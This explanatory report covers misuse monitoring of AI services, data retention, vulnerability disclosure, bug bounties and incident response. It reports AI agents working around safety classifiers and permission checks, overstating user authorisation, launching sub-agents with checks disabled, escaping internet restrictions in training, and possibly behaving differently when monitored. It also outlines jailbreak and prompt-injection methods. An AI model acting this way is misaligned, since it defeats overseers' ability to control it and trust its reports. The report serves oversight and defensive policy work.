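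Human judgment is also imperfect. A reviewer who sees a request for the symptoms of a particular poisoning may be unable to tell whether it came from a nurse or a murderer. Research cited by Rao and colleagues found that reliable labels for live data are often late, expensive or unavailable. Rao and colleagues also note that people may not keep up with live monitoring as a service grows. In the same report, workshop participants asked how human reviewers should share the work with models that act as judges, but they didn't settle on an answer.

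Companies also have to control what their reviewers see. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes how the company does this for business data from its most capable models. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example when an automated system has flagged possible harm. A tamper-proof log records every access, and reviewers cannot suppress entries. This makes improper access harder to hide, provided that someone checks the log.

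### From a conversation to an account

A series of harmless-looking requests can add up to something harmful. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. A classifier that examines each conversation separately may reasonably pass both. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. A single variation may look like a typing error, but 300 within an hour do not look accidental.

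OpenAI uses both automated systems and human reviewers to monitor for misuse, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. The article quotes the company as saying it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

Counting alarms by account also eases the base-rate problem. Suppose the 10 million daily conversations come from 5 million accounts with two conversations each. In a month, the detector will produce about 300,000 false alarms. If these fall at random, only about 170 innocent accounts will collect three or more, which is few enough for an investigator to review. A person who misuses the service ten times in that month will almost certainly collect at least three.

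False alarms are concentrated among certain users. A security researcher or a crime novelist may set off the detector every working day, and will look more suspicious by this method than a careful criminal who asks only once. A reviewer who can see two years of chapters in the account's history will recognise the novelist, but this requires reading even more of an innocent person's conversations.

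An account isn't always the right unit to monitor, because it may belong to a company with 4,000 employees or a thief may be using it. Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some misuse involved stolen customer credentials, which it finds difficult to detect unless it can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour. A burst of requests at 3 a.m. from a new country could be a sign of theft, but the customer may also have just opened an office there.

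### What investigators do with a lead

When a pattern looks serious, an investigator reads the flagged conversations, looks for other accounts with the same payment details, habits or wording, and tries to work out what the suspects are doing. Much of the evidence may be outside the AI service, for instance on a fake dating profile or a website they run.

OpenAI has published case studies of its investigations into malicious use. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) contains ten cases, including a probable job scam from Cambodia, comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines, and covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams and several more influence operations. OpenAI describes this kind of investigation as a still-evolving discipline.

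These cases show that investigators can find real operations, including ones that no single message would have revealed, but not what share of operations they find. A company that publishes ten cases may have caught nearly all operations or very few, and a rise from ten to twenty could mean more crime, better detection or a larger team.

### Studying conversations in aggregate

Using classifiers or investigators requires some idea of what to look for. Developers can find unexpected uses by analysing conversations in bulk. Typically, a model summarises each conversation without names or other identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and a model then gives each group a title and description. Analysts see the groups and their sizes without opening the conversations. They might investigate if, for example, a group titled "asks for help resetting another person's phone" tripled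 in size in a week.

Anthropic's Clio is one such tool. Its developers, whom Rao and colleagues cite, acknowledge that it can't definitively determine what users intend. The phone group, for example, might contain thieves, worried parents and repair shop staff. The developers also acknowledge that Clio's findings may not apply to other AI systems and that the full effects on society can't be determined from chat data alone.

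The developers also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Grouping together 40,000 people who ask about medicines reveals nothing about any of them. Grouping together six people who ask about a rare drug in one small town is more useful to someone investigating a bad batch of it, but might let neighbours identify all six.

Summarizing conversations does not automatically protect users' privacy. *CanaryBench* (2026) tests whether summaries of grouped conversations leak identifying details. If a summary includes an email address, for example, readers can connect a real person with a sensitive topic. The paper recommends cautious defaults for published summaries and clear limits on access and retention. It also recommends considering differential privacy for statistics, which adds a measured amount of random noise so that the published figure barely depends on any one person's data.

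### The argument over 30 days

A provider needs to keep data to look for patterns over time, but many business customers had chosen services that keep none. Under zero data retention, the provider discards the prompt and response after processing each request. Automated checks can still run during processing. But if the 300 variations of a prompt arrive one by one and the provider discards each before the next arrives, it may never notice that they are related.

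OpenAI's ordinary version of zero retention requires the company's approval and excludes customer content from the abuse logs. OpenAI says that a customer who uses it becomes responsible for making sure its users follow the rules. OpenAI still keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material and reviews them manually, because the law requires it to report such material. It can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for some models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and may then keep and read flagged content. It gives the customer written notice in advance, which is fair to an honest business but also warns a dishonest one.

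In June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' data retention for everyone who used its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5. Its reason was that some attacks can be detected only by analysing many requests together. The company expected the policy to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a risk report quoted by Channel Insider.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that on 19 August OpenAI announced an alternative to data retention for its most advanced models. Anthropic presented its own alternative in September, less than three months after launching the models subject to its retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called this a reversal.

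In both designs, the customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, where the provider's automated systems examine them for patterns. OpenAI is also offering storage on its own infrastructure, with content encrypted using keys that only the customer holds. The designs differ in what happens after an alert. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. In Anthropic's design, the flags go to the customer, whose own staff review them.

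This solves a problem for banks, hospitals and law firms, which often have strict rules about who may see their information. However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. This may be manageable for a single firm. A firm with 50,000 conversations a day, using the two-stage system from the example, would get a false alarm about every other day.

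The designs work best when an employee or someone with a stolen password misuses the system without the customer's approval. They work less well when the customer itself is responsible, because the alert then goes to the people it is about. OpenAI's signal of category and severity is useful in that case, but if about half of all alerts are false, a label such as "cyber, severe" is weak evidence for cutting off a business. OpenAI can ask the customer for more information, but the customer can refuse.

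A thirty-day retention period is also short. If an attacker spreads a project over four months, the provider will have deleted most of the logs by the end, unless an early step was flagged. Anthropic keeps flagged data for longer, which helps it investigate users it already suspects. To catch anyone else, the provider has to notice the pattern within thirty days.

### The privacy objection

Some critics object to the monitoring itself. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and violent partners, and some will stop doing so if they think a stranger might read the conversation. *CanaryBench* raises this concern even about published summaries of conversations, because fear of exposure could deter people in a mental health crisis or an abusive home from seeking help, a harm that would never appear in a misuse report.

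Stored conversations can also be used for other purposes if a court demands them, a hacker steals them, or the provider finds a new use for them. The consultancy Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that safety monitoring had come close to "potential government visibility". Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations may keep personal data only as long as they need it for a specified purpose. Preventing misuse can be such a purpose, but the provider still has to justify what data it collects and how long it keeps it.

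One reply is that leaving systems unmonitored also harms people, including their privacy. In the parcel example, customers' home addresses were exposed because nobody was monitoring the chatbot. Another is that automated checks can cover most conversations, so that employees read only a few. Keeping logs only briefly also limits what anyone can steal or demand later.

These replies are persuasive for narrow monitoring of serious harm. They are weaker when a provider keeps everything in case it proves useful, or checks for minor rule-breaking with a classifier whose flags are wrong 99 times in 100. The base-rate example concerns privacy as well as staffing, because the second check keeps reviewers from opening the conversations of nearly 10,000 innocent people a day. Customer-held storage answers the objection only for businesses that can get it. It does not help people with free accounts,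 whose conversations Anthropic, for one, already kept before the new policy.

### Beyond the provider's view

An attacker who opens 20 accounts can keep the activity on each one too low to attract attention. The provider may be able to link the accounts through payments or timing, but not if the attacker spreads the work among several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that had returned after an earlier disruption. It used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models, so OpenAI could see the prompts but would have to look elsewhere for the videos.

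OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reported that malicious activity was usually not confined to one platform. Malicious users typically combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and some used different models for different stages of their work. Each AI company may therefore see only a stage that looks harmless, such as a translation, and the companies could recognise the operation only by comparing what they had seen.

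Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without using the developer's servers, so the developer can't log prompts or suspend accounts. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that such models are harder to monitor and impossible to retract. They also said that people modify models to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations were not monitoring for this.

The developer of an open-weight model can still read public forums, examine modified versions that people have published, and take reports from outsiders. A company that hosts the model for others can log requests much as the provider of a closed model does, and a deployer can monitor its own product. But no one can see every use, and someone who misuses the model on a private computer may not appear in any log.

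### What agents change

A conversation log captures most of what a chatbot does, but perhaps only a small part of what an agent does. For example, a user might ask an agent to "book me a hotel in Lyon" and get the reply "done" ten minutes later. In between, the agent may have searched 15 websites, read the user's calendar, entered a card number and agreed to a cancellation fee. A log of the two messages would not show these steps, and would not reveal a mistake even if the agent had booked a hotel in Lyon, New York, instead of Lyon, France.

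A useful agent log records, for each action, which tool the agent called, what it sent, what came back, which permission it used and whether a person approved it. The OECD's questionnaire lists logging of agent actions separately from monitoring. This distinction is helpful because a company can have a complete log that nobody examines until something goes wrong.

Of the 31 reporting organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. The OECD found that their uses range from a few internal research agents to agent features in thousands of product releases. Twenty of them report practices for identifying agent risks, and 16 describe how agents fit into their risk management over a system's life. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and memory an agent can reach and the other systems it connects to.

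The other 18 may do such assessments without describing them. Any that don't do them will find it hard to decide what to log. For example, a firm that has assessed only the model behind its invoice assistant might record every answer but overlook outgoing emails. Small organisations can do these assessments too. One firm with fewer than ten employees checks which tools and connectors each AI product can reach, and what the product could do without human involvement.

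Once developers have logged a system's actions, they can use anomaly detection, which learns the normal pattern of activity and flags departures from it. The invoice assistant usually opens one or two documents at a time and emails people it has emailed before. When it opens 11 and sends them to a new address, software can raise an alarm without having to interpret the hidden instruction. The base-rate problem applies here too, because accountants sometimes send 11 documents to a new address, especially at the end of the tax year.

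Developers also need to monitor what the agent does, even when the user is honest. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. When the company monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, a later model, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, the model started subordinate agents with the permission checks turned off. Anthropic put these cases at fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. That could still mean several hundred cases in 10 million outputs, and the figure covers only cases the monitoring caught.

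Such cases are a good reason to keep the log where the agent can't alter it. They also mean that an agent's own account of its permissions is unreliable. Some researchers whom Rao and colleagues cite warn that a model may behave well when it detects monitoring and differently when it doesn't. A low count would then be weaker evidence that the model behaves well.

Interacting agents can cause problems that are hard to see by looking at any one of them. For example, a shop's pricing agent might raise a price because demand is up, while a customer's purchasing agent buys more because the price is rising. Both agents follow their instructions, and each company's log shows sensible decisions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), an Australian government report, treats governing interacting agents as different from governing single ones. In its questionnaire, the OECD asks organisations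 that assess these risks how they monitor interactions between their own agents and others.

According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every agent in a large system at the same instant. Giving each agent an identifier would help, but no standard for this is mature yet. Identifiers also create a privacy risk, because the times and details of an agent's activities may be enough to reveal its user.

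Monitoring an agent is of limited use unless someone can stop it. A reviewer can still correct a bad answer the next day, but an agent can send hundreds of emails before anyone checks its work. The emergency controls in the OECD's question 13, such as interrupting a task or revoking permissions, are meant to stop agents in time. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, advises organisations to plan for control from the start by limiting the tools and outside systems that agents can reach, and by managing agents' identities and access so their actions can be traced.

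These controls work only if they sit outside the model. An agent may carry on after a typed instruction to stop, which OpenAI gives as an example of a risk that develops during a task. Cancelling the agent's password for the email system doesn't depend on its cooperation. The operator also has to cancel any access the agent has passed on to subordinate agents and check for unfinished work, because an agent stopped between deleting old customer records and saving the new ones will have lost the data.

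## How outsiders report vulnerabilities to developers

An outsider can quickly find a problem that a provider's monitoring has missed for weeks. In the invoice example, the provider did not notice the February theft until the researcher wrote in. Software companies have long had a process for handling such reports, and AI developers have adopted it with mixed success.

The usual process is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and agrees with the developer when to repair it and make it public. *Encouraging Vulnerability Treatment* (Bernat, 2021), written for policy makers for the OECD, explains that the aim is to spread knowledge of the flaw without giving attackers a head start.

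### From a private email to a public notice

The finder first works out what the flaw does while causing as little harm as possible. The researcher in the invoice example used imaginary clients for this reason. The finder then tells the developer privately which version was tested, how to trigger the flaw and what an attacker could gain from it. The developer should acknowledge the report quickly, because a finder who hears nothing for a month may decide that nobody is reading and publish anyway.

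Next, an engineer tries to reproduce the flaw. If that works, the developer rates its severity, often on a scale from 0 to 10 that reflects how easy the attack is and how much damage it could do. The rating influences how soon work on a repair begins and how much the finder earns. Once the developer has tested and released the repair, it publishes an advisory, a notice listing the affected versions and what users should do. The flaw may also receive a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that security software uses to warn organisations about outdated products.

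Publication matters because a patch protects only the people who install it. Bernat cites a 2019 survey in which 60% of respondents blamed at least one breach on an available patch that nobody had applied.

Developers sometimes skip this last step. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes one case. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, used prompt injection, the trick in the invoice example, to make three companies' coding agents reveal secret access keys. Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and asked whether the technique could expose more sensitive data. It could, and in November the company raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first called the problem a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, but paid $500 in March. Google paid an undisclosed amount.

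None of the three published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. Anthropic added to the security notes in its documentation, but a customer running an older version would have found them only by chance. A hundred dollars is very little for a flaw so near the top of the scale, and a finder who feels underpaid has less reason to report the next one privately.

### What the two ISO standards cover

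In question 12 of version 2.0, the OECD includes a box for disclosure programmes that follow international standards, and gives ISO/IEC 29147 and ISO/IEC 30111 as examples. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a developer receives reports from outsiders, keeps in touch with them and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, from checking a report to developing, testing and releasing a fix.

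In the invoice example, 29147 covers the security address and the reply to the researcher, while 30111 covers reproducing the attack and restricting the email function. A company that follows only 29147 may answer every report without fixing anything, and outsiders may have no way to reach the engineers at a company that follows only 30111.

Both standards predate today's chatbots. Their general advice still applies, because AI developers also need a working inbox for vulnerability reports, but several of the steps are harder when the flaw is in a model's behaviour.

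### Where AI flaws fit badly

The first difficulty is reproducing the reported attack, because a model may respond differently each time. Suppose an attack works in 5% of attempts. An engineer who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing it fail every time and may reject a correct report. The engineer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. If a new filter then cuts the success rate to 1%, there is a more than 50% chance that another 59 attempts will all fail, and the engineer may close the report although the attack still works.

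Flaws in AI models are also often harder to repair satisfactorily. A conventional flaw usually comes from a mistake in particular lines of code, which a programmer can correct. To fix a model, the developer may have to retrain it, which can change other behaviour, or add a filter, which can block innocent requests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix them only partly and can be expensive or reduce performance. The invoice firm avoided these problems by limiting what its assistant could do. This made it harder for a thief to profit from hidden instructions, though the model remained as susceptible to them as before.

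Disclosure is harder to time when a flaw can only be partly repaired. With ordinary software, the finder waits for an agreed period while the developer prepares a patch, and then the flaw becomes public. If there is no complete repair by then, publishing the flaw may help attackers, but withholding it leaves users unaware of a risk they could reduce themselves. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which they call disclosure datasets. Developers would get time to adapt and would split the cost of preparing the data. However, a customer with an exposed assistant might wait months for the next batch, so batches suit variations on known attacks better than new flaws that customers can guard against immediately.

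One flaw may also affect many models. Bieringer and colleagues argue that most weaknesses in AI are already known and apply to almost any model, so reports should focus on which ones attackers exploit and how. These reports are hard to check because developers seldom let outsiders inspect their models. The proposed solution is to identify the flaw's underlying cause and demonstrate it on a public model, so that other companies could test their own systems without seeing the first company's secrets. This requires identifying the cause correctly, which Bieringer and colleagues concede may sometimes be impossible.

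It can also be unclear who should fix the flaw. The laboratory that developed the invoice assistant's model could say that the software firm gave the model too much freedom to send email. The firm could reply that a model shouldn't follow instructions in an invoice. Both would have a point, and they could send the researcher back and forth for weeks.

### Whether a harmful answer counts as a vulnerability

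Developers disagree most about flaws in a model's output. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies, of which 48 mentioned AI-specific flaws. They counted how often those policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
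| Model extraction (copying a model, for example through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that resemble conventional security failures or threaten the company's own property. They most often exclude other flaws on the grounds that the flaw has no demonstrable effect on security or that the model is behaving as expected. Google also says in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

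Google's first reason is sound when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but much weaker when the chatbot explains how to make a weapon, because the victims would be outside the session. The difficulty of a complete fix is also a poor reason to refuse information, since a developer can't judge how well its safeguards work without knowing how people defeat them.

Companies have better reasons not to pay for every bad answer from a chatbot: the payments would soon exhaust their budgets, and their engineers would learn nothing new from most reports. They can still accept reports without paying for them. Some companies that exclude AI flaws from their rewards take reports of them through a separate channel, which seems reasonable if somebody reads them.

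Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving AI companies. Most concerned harmful content, whereas companies and academic researchers focused on technical flaws. A disclosure system built around conventional security will therefore tend to miss the failures most often reported in the news.

### Finding somewhere to send a report

Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the 264 companies had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Another 40% paid bounties, 16% had a disclosure programme without payment, and about 8% gave only a contact address or similar channel. Among policies that mentioned AI, 65% stated how soon the company would respond, compared with 31% of those that did not.

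Even where channels exist, AI researchers often don't know about them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, but most asked only for the model's name or left other details to an open text box. Developers said they also needed to know the model's version and how the reporter had accessed it.

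A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to complete a different form for each. If she reports it to only one company, the others may never learn of it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports to competitors.

Their remedy, FLARE-AI, is a single open-source form. It begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. Reporters must complete six fields and can complete up to 30. They can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once.

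The form includes a question about child abuse material because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime, for example if a researcher attaches a generated image to prove that a safeguard failed. The form directs such cases to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept them as ordinary reports. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database offered guidance on this.

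Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form produces more reports or faster repairs. They acknowledge that a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason the system doesn't store reports centrally by default.

An easier form could worsen the problem of false reports. People can now use AI to write plausible reports of flaws that don't exist, and an engineer may need hours to confirm that there is nothing to fix. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites responses including new rules against low-quality AI submissions at Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, and deposits that finders would pay when they submit a report. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026. A deposit would discourage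 spam, but it would also discourage students and people in poorer countries who have found real flaws. Requiring evidence that another person can reproduce seems fairer, although such evidence is harder to supply for AI flaws.

### What the bug bounties pay for

The code of conduct only encourages developers to consider bounties, but the largest developers now run several bounty programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate programmes for conventional security problems, such as a stolen password database, and for problems with their models' behaviour, such as a defeated safeguard.

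OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that could cause harm but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. These problems include prompt injections that take control of a user's agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to evade account suspensions. The program excludes ordinary jailbreaks. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

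An attack on an agent must work at least half the time to qualify. This rule keeps reviewers from investigating accidents, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 30% of the time would not qualify, yet a criminal who tried it on 1,000 agents could expect to take control of about 300.

Developers run separate, better-paid programmes for jailbreaks, mainly concerning biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both look for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across many dangerous questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered a top reward of $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to all ten of the company's test questions. OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent in July and doubled the reward to $50,000.

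Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000, compared with $15,000 in 2024. The company runs it through HackerOne, a firm that manages bounties for other organisations, and gives participants free access to a version of its latest model with the current safeguards. Anthropic also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media or public forums, even if the reporter did not devise them.

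| Programme | Main scope | Does it cover jailbreaks? | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Generally no | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Safeguards against biological misuse | Yes, universal ones | $50,000 |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Safeguards against biological misuse | Yes, universal ones | $35,000 |
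| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Harmful actions, data theft and other abuse of AI products | No | $30,000 with bonuses |

Google announced its AI vulnerability reward programme in October 2025. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists basic rewards of up to $20,000 for making a flagship product take unauthorised actions, $15,000 for extracting sensitive data, and up to $5,000 for lesser problems such as help with phishing. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions) were outside the scope, though Google still wanted them reported. A hidden instruction that made an agent send out private files could presumably still qualify as data theft.

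Published results are mostly total payouts. By October 2025, Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products, while its reward programmes as a whole paid nearly $12 million in 2024 alone. Neither figure shows how many of the AI flaws were serious or how quickly Google fixed them.

Rewards also influence which vulnerabilities people look for. As *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains, Anthropic raised its payments for universal jailbreaks and cut those for attacks that answered fewer questions. It also added a 5% bonus for each further answer with at least three quarters of the detail that an unprotected model would give. These changes make sense if the greatest danger is a jailbreak that works across an entire subject. But a criminal may need only one answer, and researchers now have less reason to look for the narrow attack that would supply it.

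OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes both require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has resolved it. Secrecy is easy to justify while an attack still works, particularly when the subject is biological weapons, but harder to justify for a general description of a resolved flaw. Other developers may have the same flaw, and without disclosure the public has to rely on the company's word that the programme works.

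In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute broadly welcomed these bounties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The two bodies suggested principles for programmes that pay for ways round safeguards and for those that only accept reports of them. They also warned that developers might mishandle the reports without the right foundations, as Professional Security noted. A developer that offers a $50,000 prize still needs engineers with time to work on what the winner found.

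### The argument over safe harbour

Researchers who test safeguards often have to break a provider's terms, for example by asking for dangerous help hundreds of times in different disguises, as an attacker would. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warned that leading companies' terms prohibited independent safety research, which exposed researchers to bans or lawsuits. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith.

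Even a small risk of a lawsuit can deter a doctoral student who can't afford a lawyer, and losing an account can abruptly end a project. Bernat describes the same problem in conventional security, where companies have threatened legal action against people who found vulnerabilities, and notes that the risk is greater when the person and the company are in different countries.

Developers have reason to fear that a broad promise not to close researchers' accounts would protect people who misuse their systems. Somebody caught extracting instructions for a pathogen could claim to be testing the safeguards. If the developer has made the promise to everyone, it may have to investigate the claim before it can stop the person.

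One compromise is a safe harbour with conditions. In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard version for AI research that its customers can adopt. It defines good-faith research as using a system solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw. An organisation that adopts it authorises such research and promises not to take legal action over it, but still decides which of its products researchers may test. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the text built on the US Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research. That policy concerns prosecutions, so a researcher still needs the company's promise as protection against a private lawsuit.

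Vetting people in advance is the other main compromise. People accepted into Anthropic's programme use a separate version of the model reserved for authorised testing, so the company can tell them apart from attackers. This addresses much of the concern about abuse. However, the company chooses who may examine it, and the arrangement does not protect researchers whose applications fail or who discover a flaw by accident.

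A sensible middle course would be to promise safe harbour publicly for low-risk testing and to vet people who test subjects such as biological weapons. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mentioned AI already included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. But a company can offer a safe harbour for conventional security research and still ban people for jailbreaking, and the OECD's safe-harbour box doesn't capture this difference.

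A company cannot promise researchers immunity from legal action by others. GitHub, for example, tells researchers that its safe harbour cannot bind third parties. A developer also cannot make it legal to possess child abuse images. Some of the protection must therefore come from governments, and Interface's *Vulnerability Disclosure* (2024) counts legal protection for finders among the basic measures every state should take.

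### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 a dispute broke out over how far outsiders may go in investigating vulnerabilities. Cathedral, a security startup, had entered Anthropic's business systems and reported the results through Anthropic's bounty programme. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's staff tried for several days to break in and failed, but that their AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. The case did not involve a flaw in an AI model.

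Cathedral said its agents gained access to meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal messages. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia, which cited a report in The Washington Post. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. It notified the makers of the faulty software.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations. Anthropic's own monitoring had detected some of the activity before the report arrived, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the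 programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems.

The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Both companies had a commercial interest in how the public saw them, since Cathedral sells security services and Anthropic was preparing to go public. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

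That judgement doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules. A finder can expose a serious weakness and still go further than necessary to prove it. Opening one harmless record is usually enough to show that outsiders can get in, while reading through salaries and messages exposes people who never agreed to take part in a test. But a finder who stops at the first record may not learn how much an attacker could reach, and the company may underrate the flaw as a result. Programmes can reduce such disputes by stating in advance how much data a finder may open, when to stop and ask, and what records to hand over. These limits matter especially when the finder uses AI agents, which work faster than anyone can supervise.

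The route through suppliers raised a further difficulty because Anthropic could authorise tests of its own systems but not of other companies' software. Anthropic also depended on those companies to make the repairs. It switched off the affected services and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed that they had closed the gaps.

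## How developers respond to an incident and record it

A developer responds to a problem in much the same way whether it learns of it from its own monitoring or from an outsider. It has to judge how serious the problem is, stop further harm, fix the problem, tell the people affected and find out why it happened. These steps often overlap. In the invoice example, the software firm turned off its assistant's email function before it knew that a customer had lost documents.

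### Judging severity

Staff start with triage, which means sorting problems by urgency before anyone has all the facts. In a note to its question on severe risks, the OECD mentions impact, reversibility and scale as possible measures. If a chatbot tells one customer the wrong opening hours, the harm is minor, easy to reverse and limited to one person. If it tells one diabetic the wrong insulin dose, it still affects only one person, but the harm could be permanent, so staff should treat it as an emergency. If it promises 90,000 shoppers a refund they aren't entitled to, nobody suffers lasting harm, but the financial cost rises every hour.

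Many companies turn these judgements into numbered severity levels. At level 1, an engineer and an executive might be called at night, while a level 4 problem might wait until Monday. It is usually safer to rate an incident too severe at first and downgrade it later, because early evidence can be misleading.

In September 2026, after an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's restrictions on internet access, the company found that it had been misreading some alerts. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, describes the mistake. When an agent failed to get the information it requested, OpenAI sometimes took this as a sign that the agent hadn't reached the outside world, although its requests had gone out, which was already a breach.

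### Who can stop the system

OpenAI's monitoring detected the September breach about 15 minutes after the agent reached an outside service, and a human reviewer began work three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), and this caused confusion about whether it should stop at all. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. The agent was still in training and had no customers, but a released agent could send many emails in that time.

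A developer can avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance who may do what. For example, the engineer on call could have permission to take any step that a colleague can undo in the morning, such as switching off a feature, while an executive decides whether to withdraw a product or call the police. Switching off a feature unnecessarily for an hour usually does much less harm than a leak that nobody can reverse, but that may not be true if a hospital ward relies on the feature.

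Many organisations don't seem to have made such arrangements. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance and security. When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, 56% didn't know, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. One in five didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly.

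### Five ways to contain the harm

Containment limits the damage while the underlying fault remains. The times in the table are rough estimates for a developer that runs the model on its own servers.

| Measure | How fast it works | What it costs legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending an account | Seconds or minutes after the decision | Nothing for most people, but a mistake cuts off an innocent user or a whole company |
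| Tightening a filter or the model's instructions | Minutes to hours for a small change, days or more for a new classifier | More refusals of harmless requests, across the whole service |
| Disabling a feature | Minutes, if engineers have built a switch for it | Everyone loses the feature |
| Restoring an earlier model | Minutes to about a day | Users lose improvements, and products tuned to the newer model may break |
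| Withdrawing the system | Minutes to hours | Everyone loses the service, including people who depend on it |

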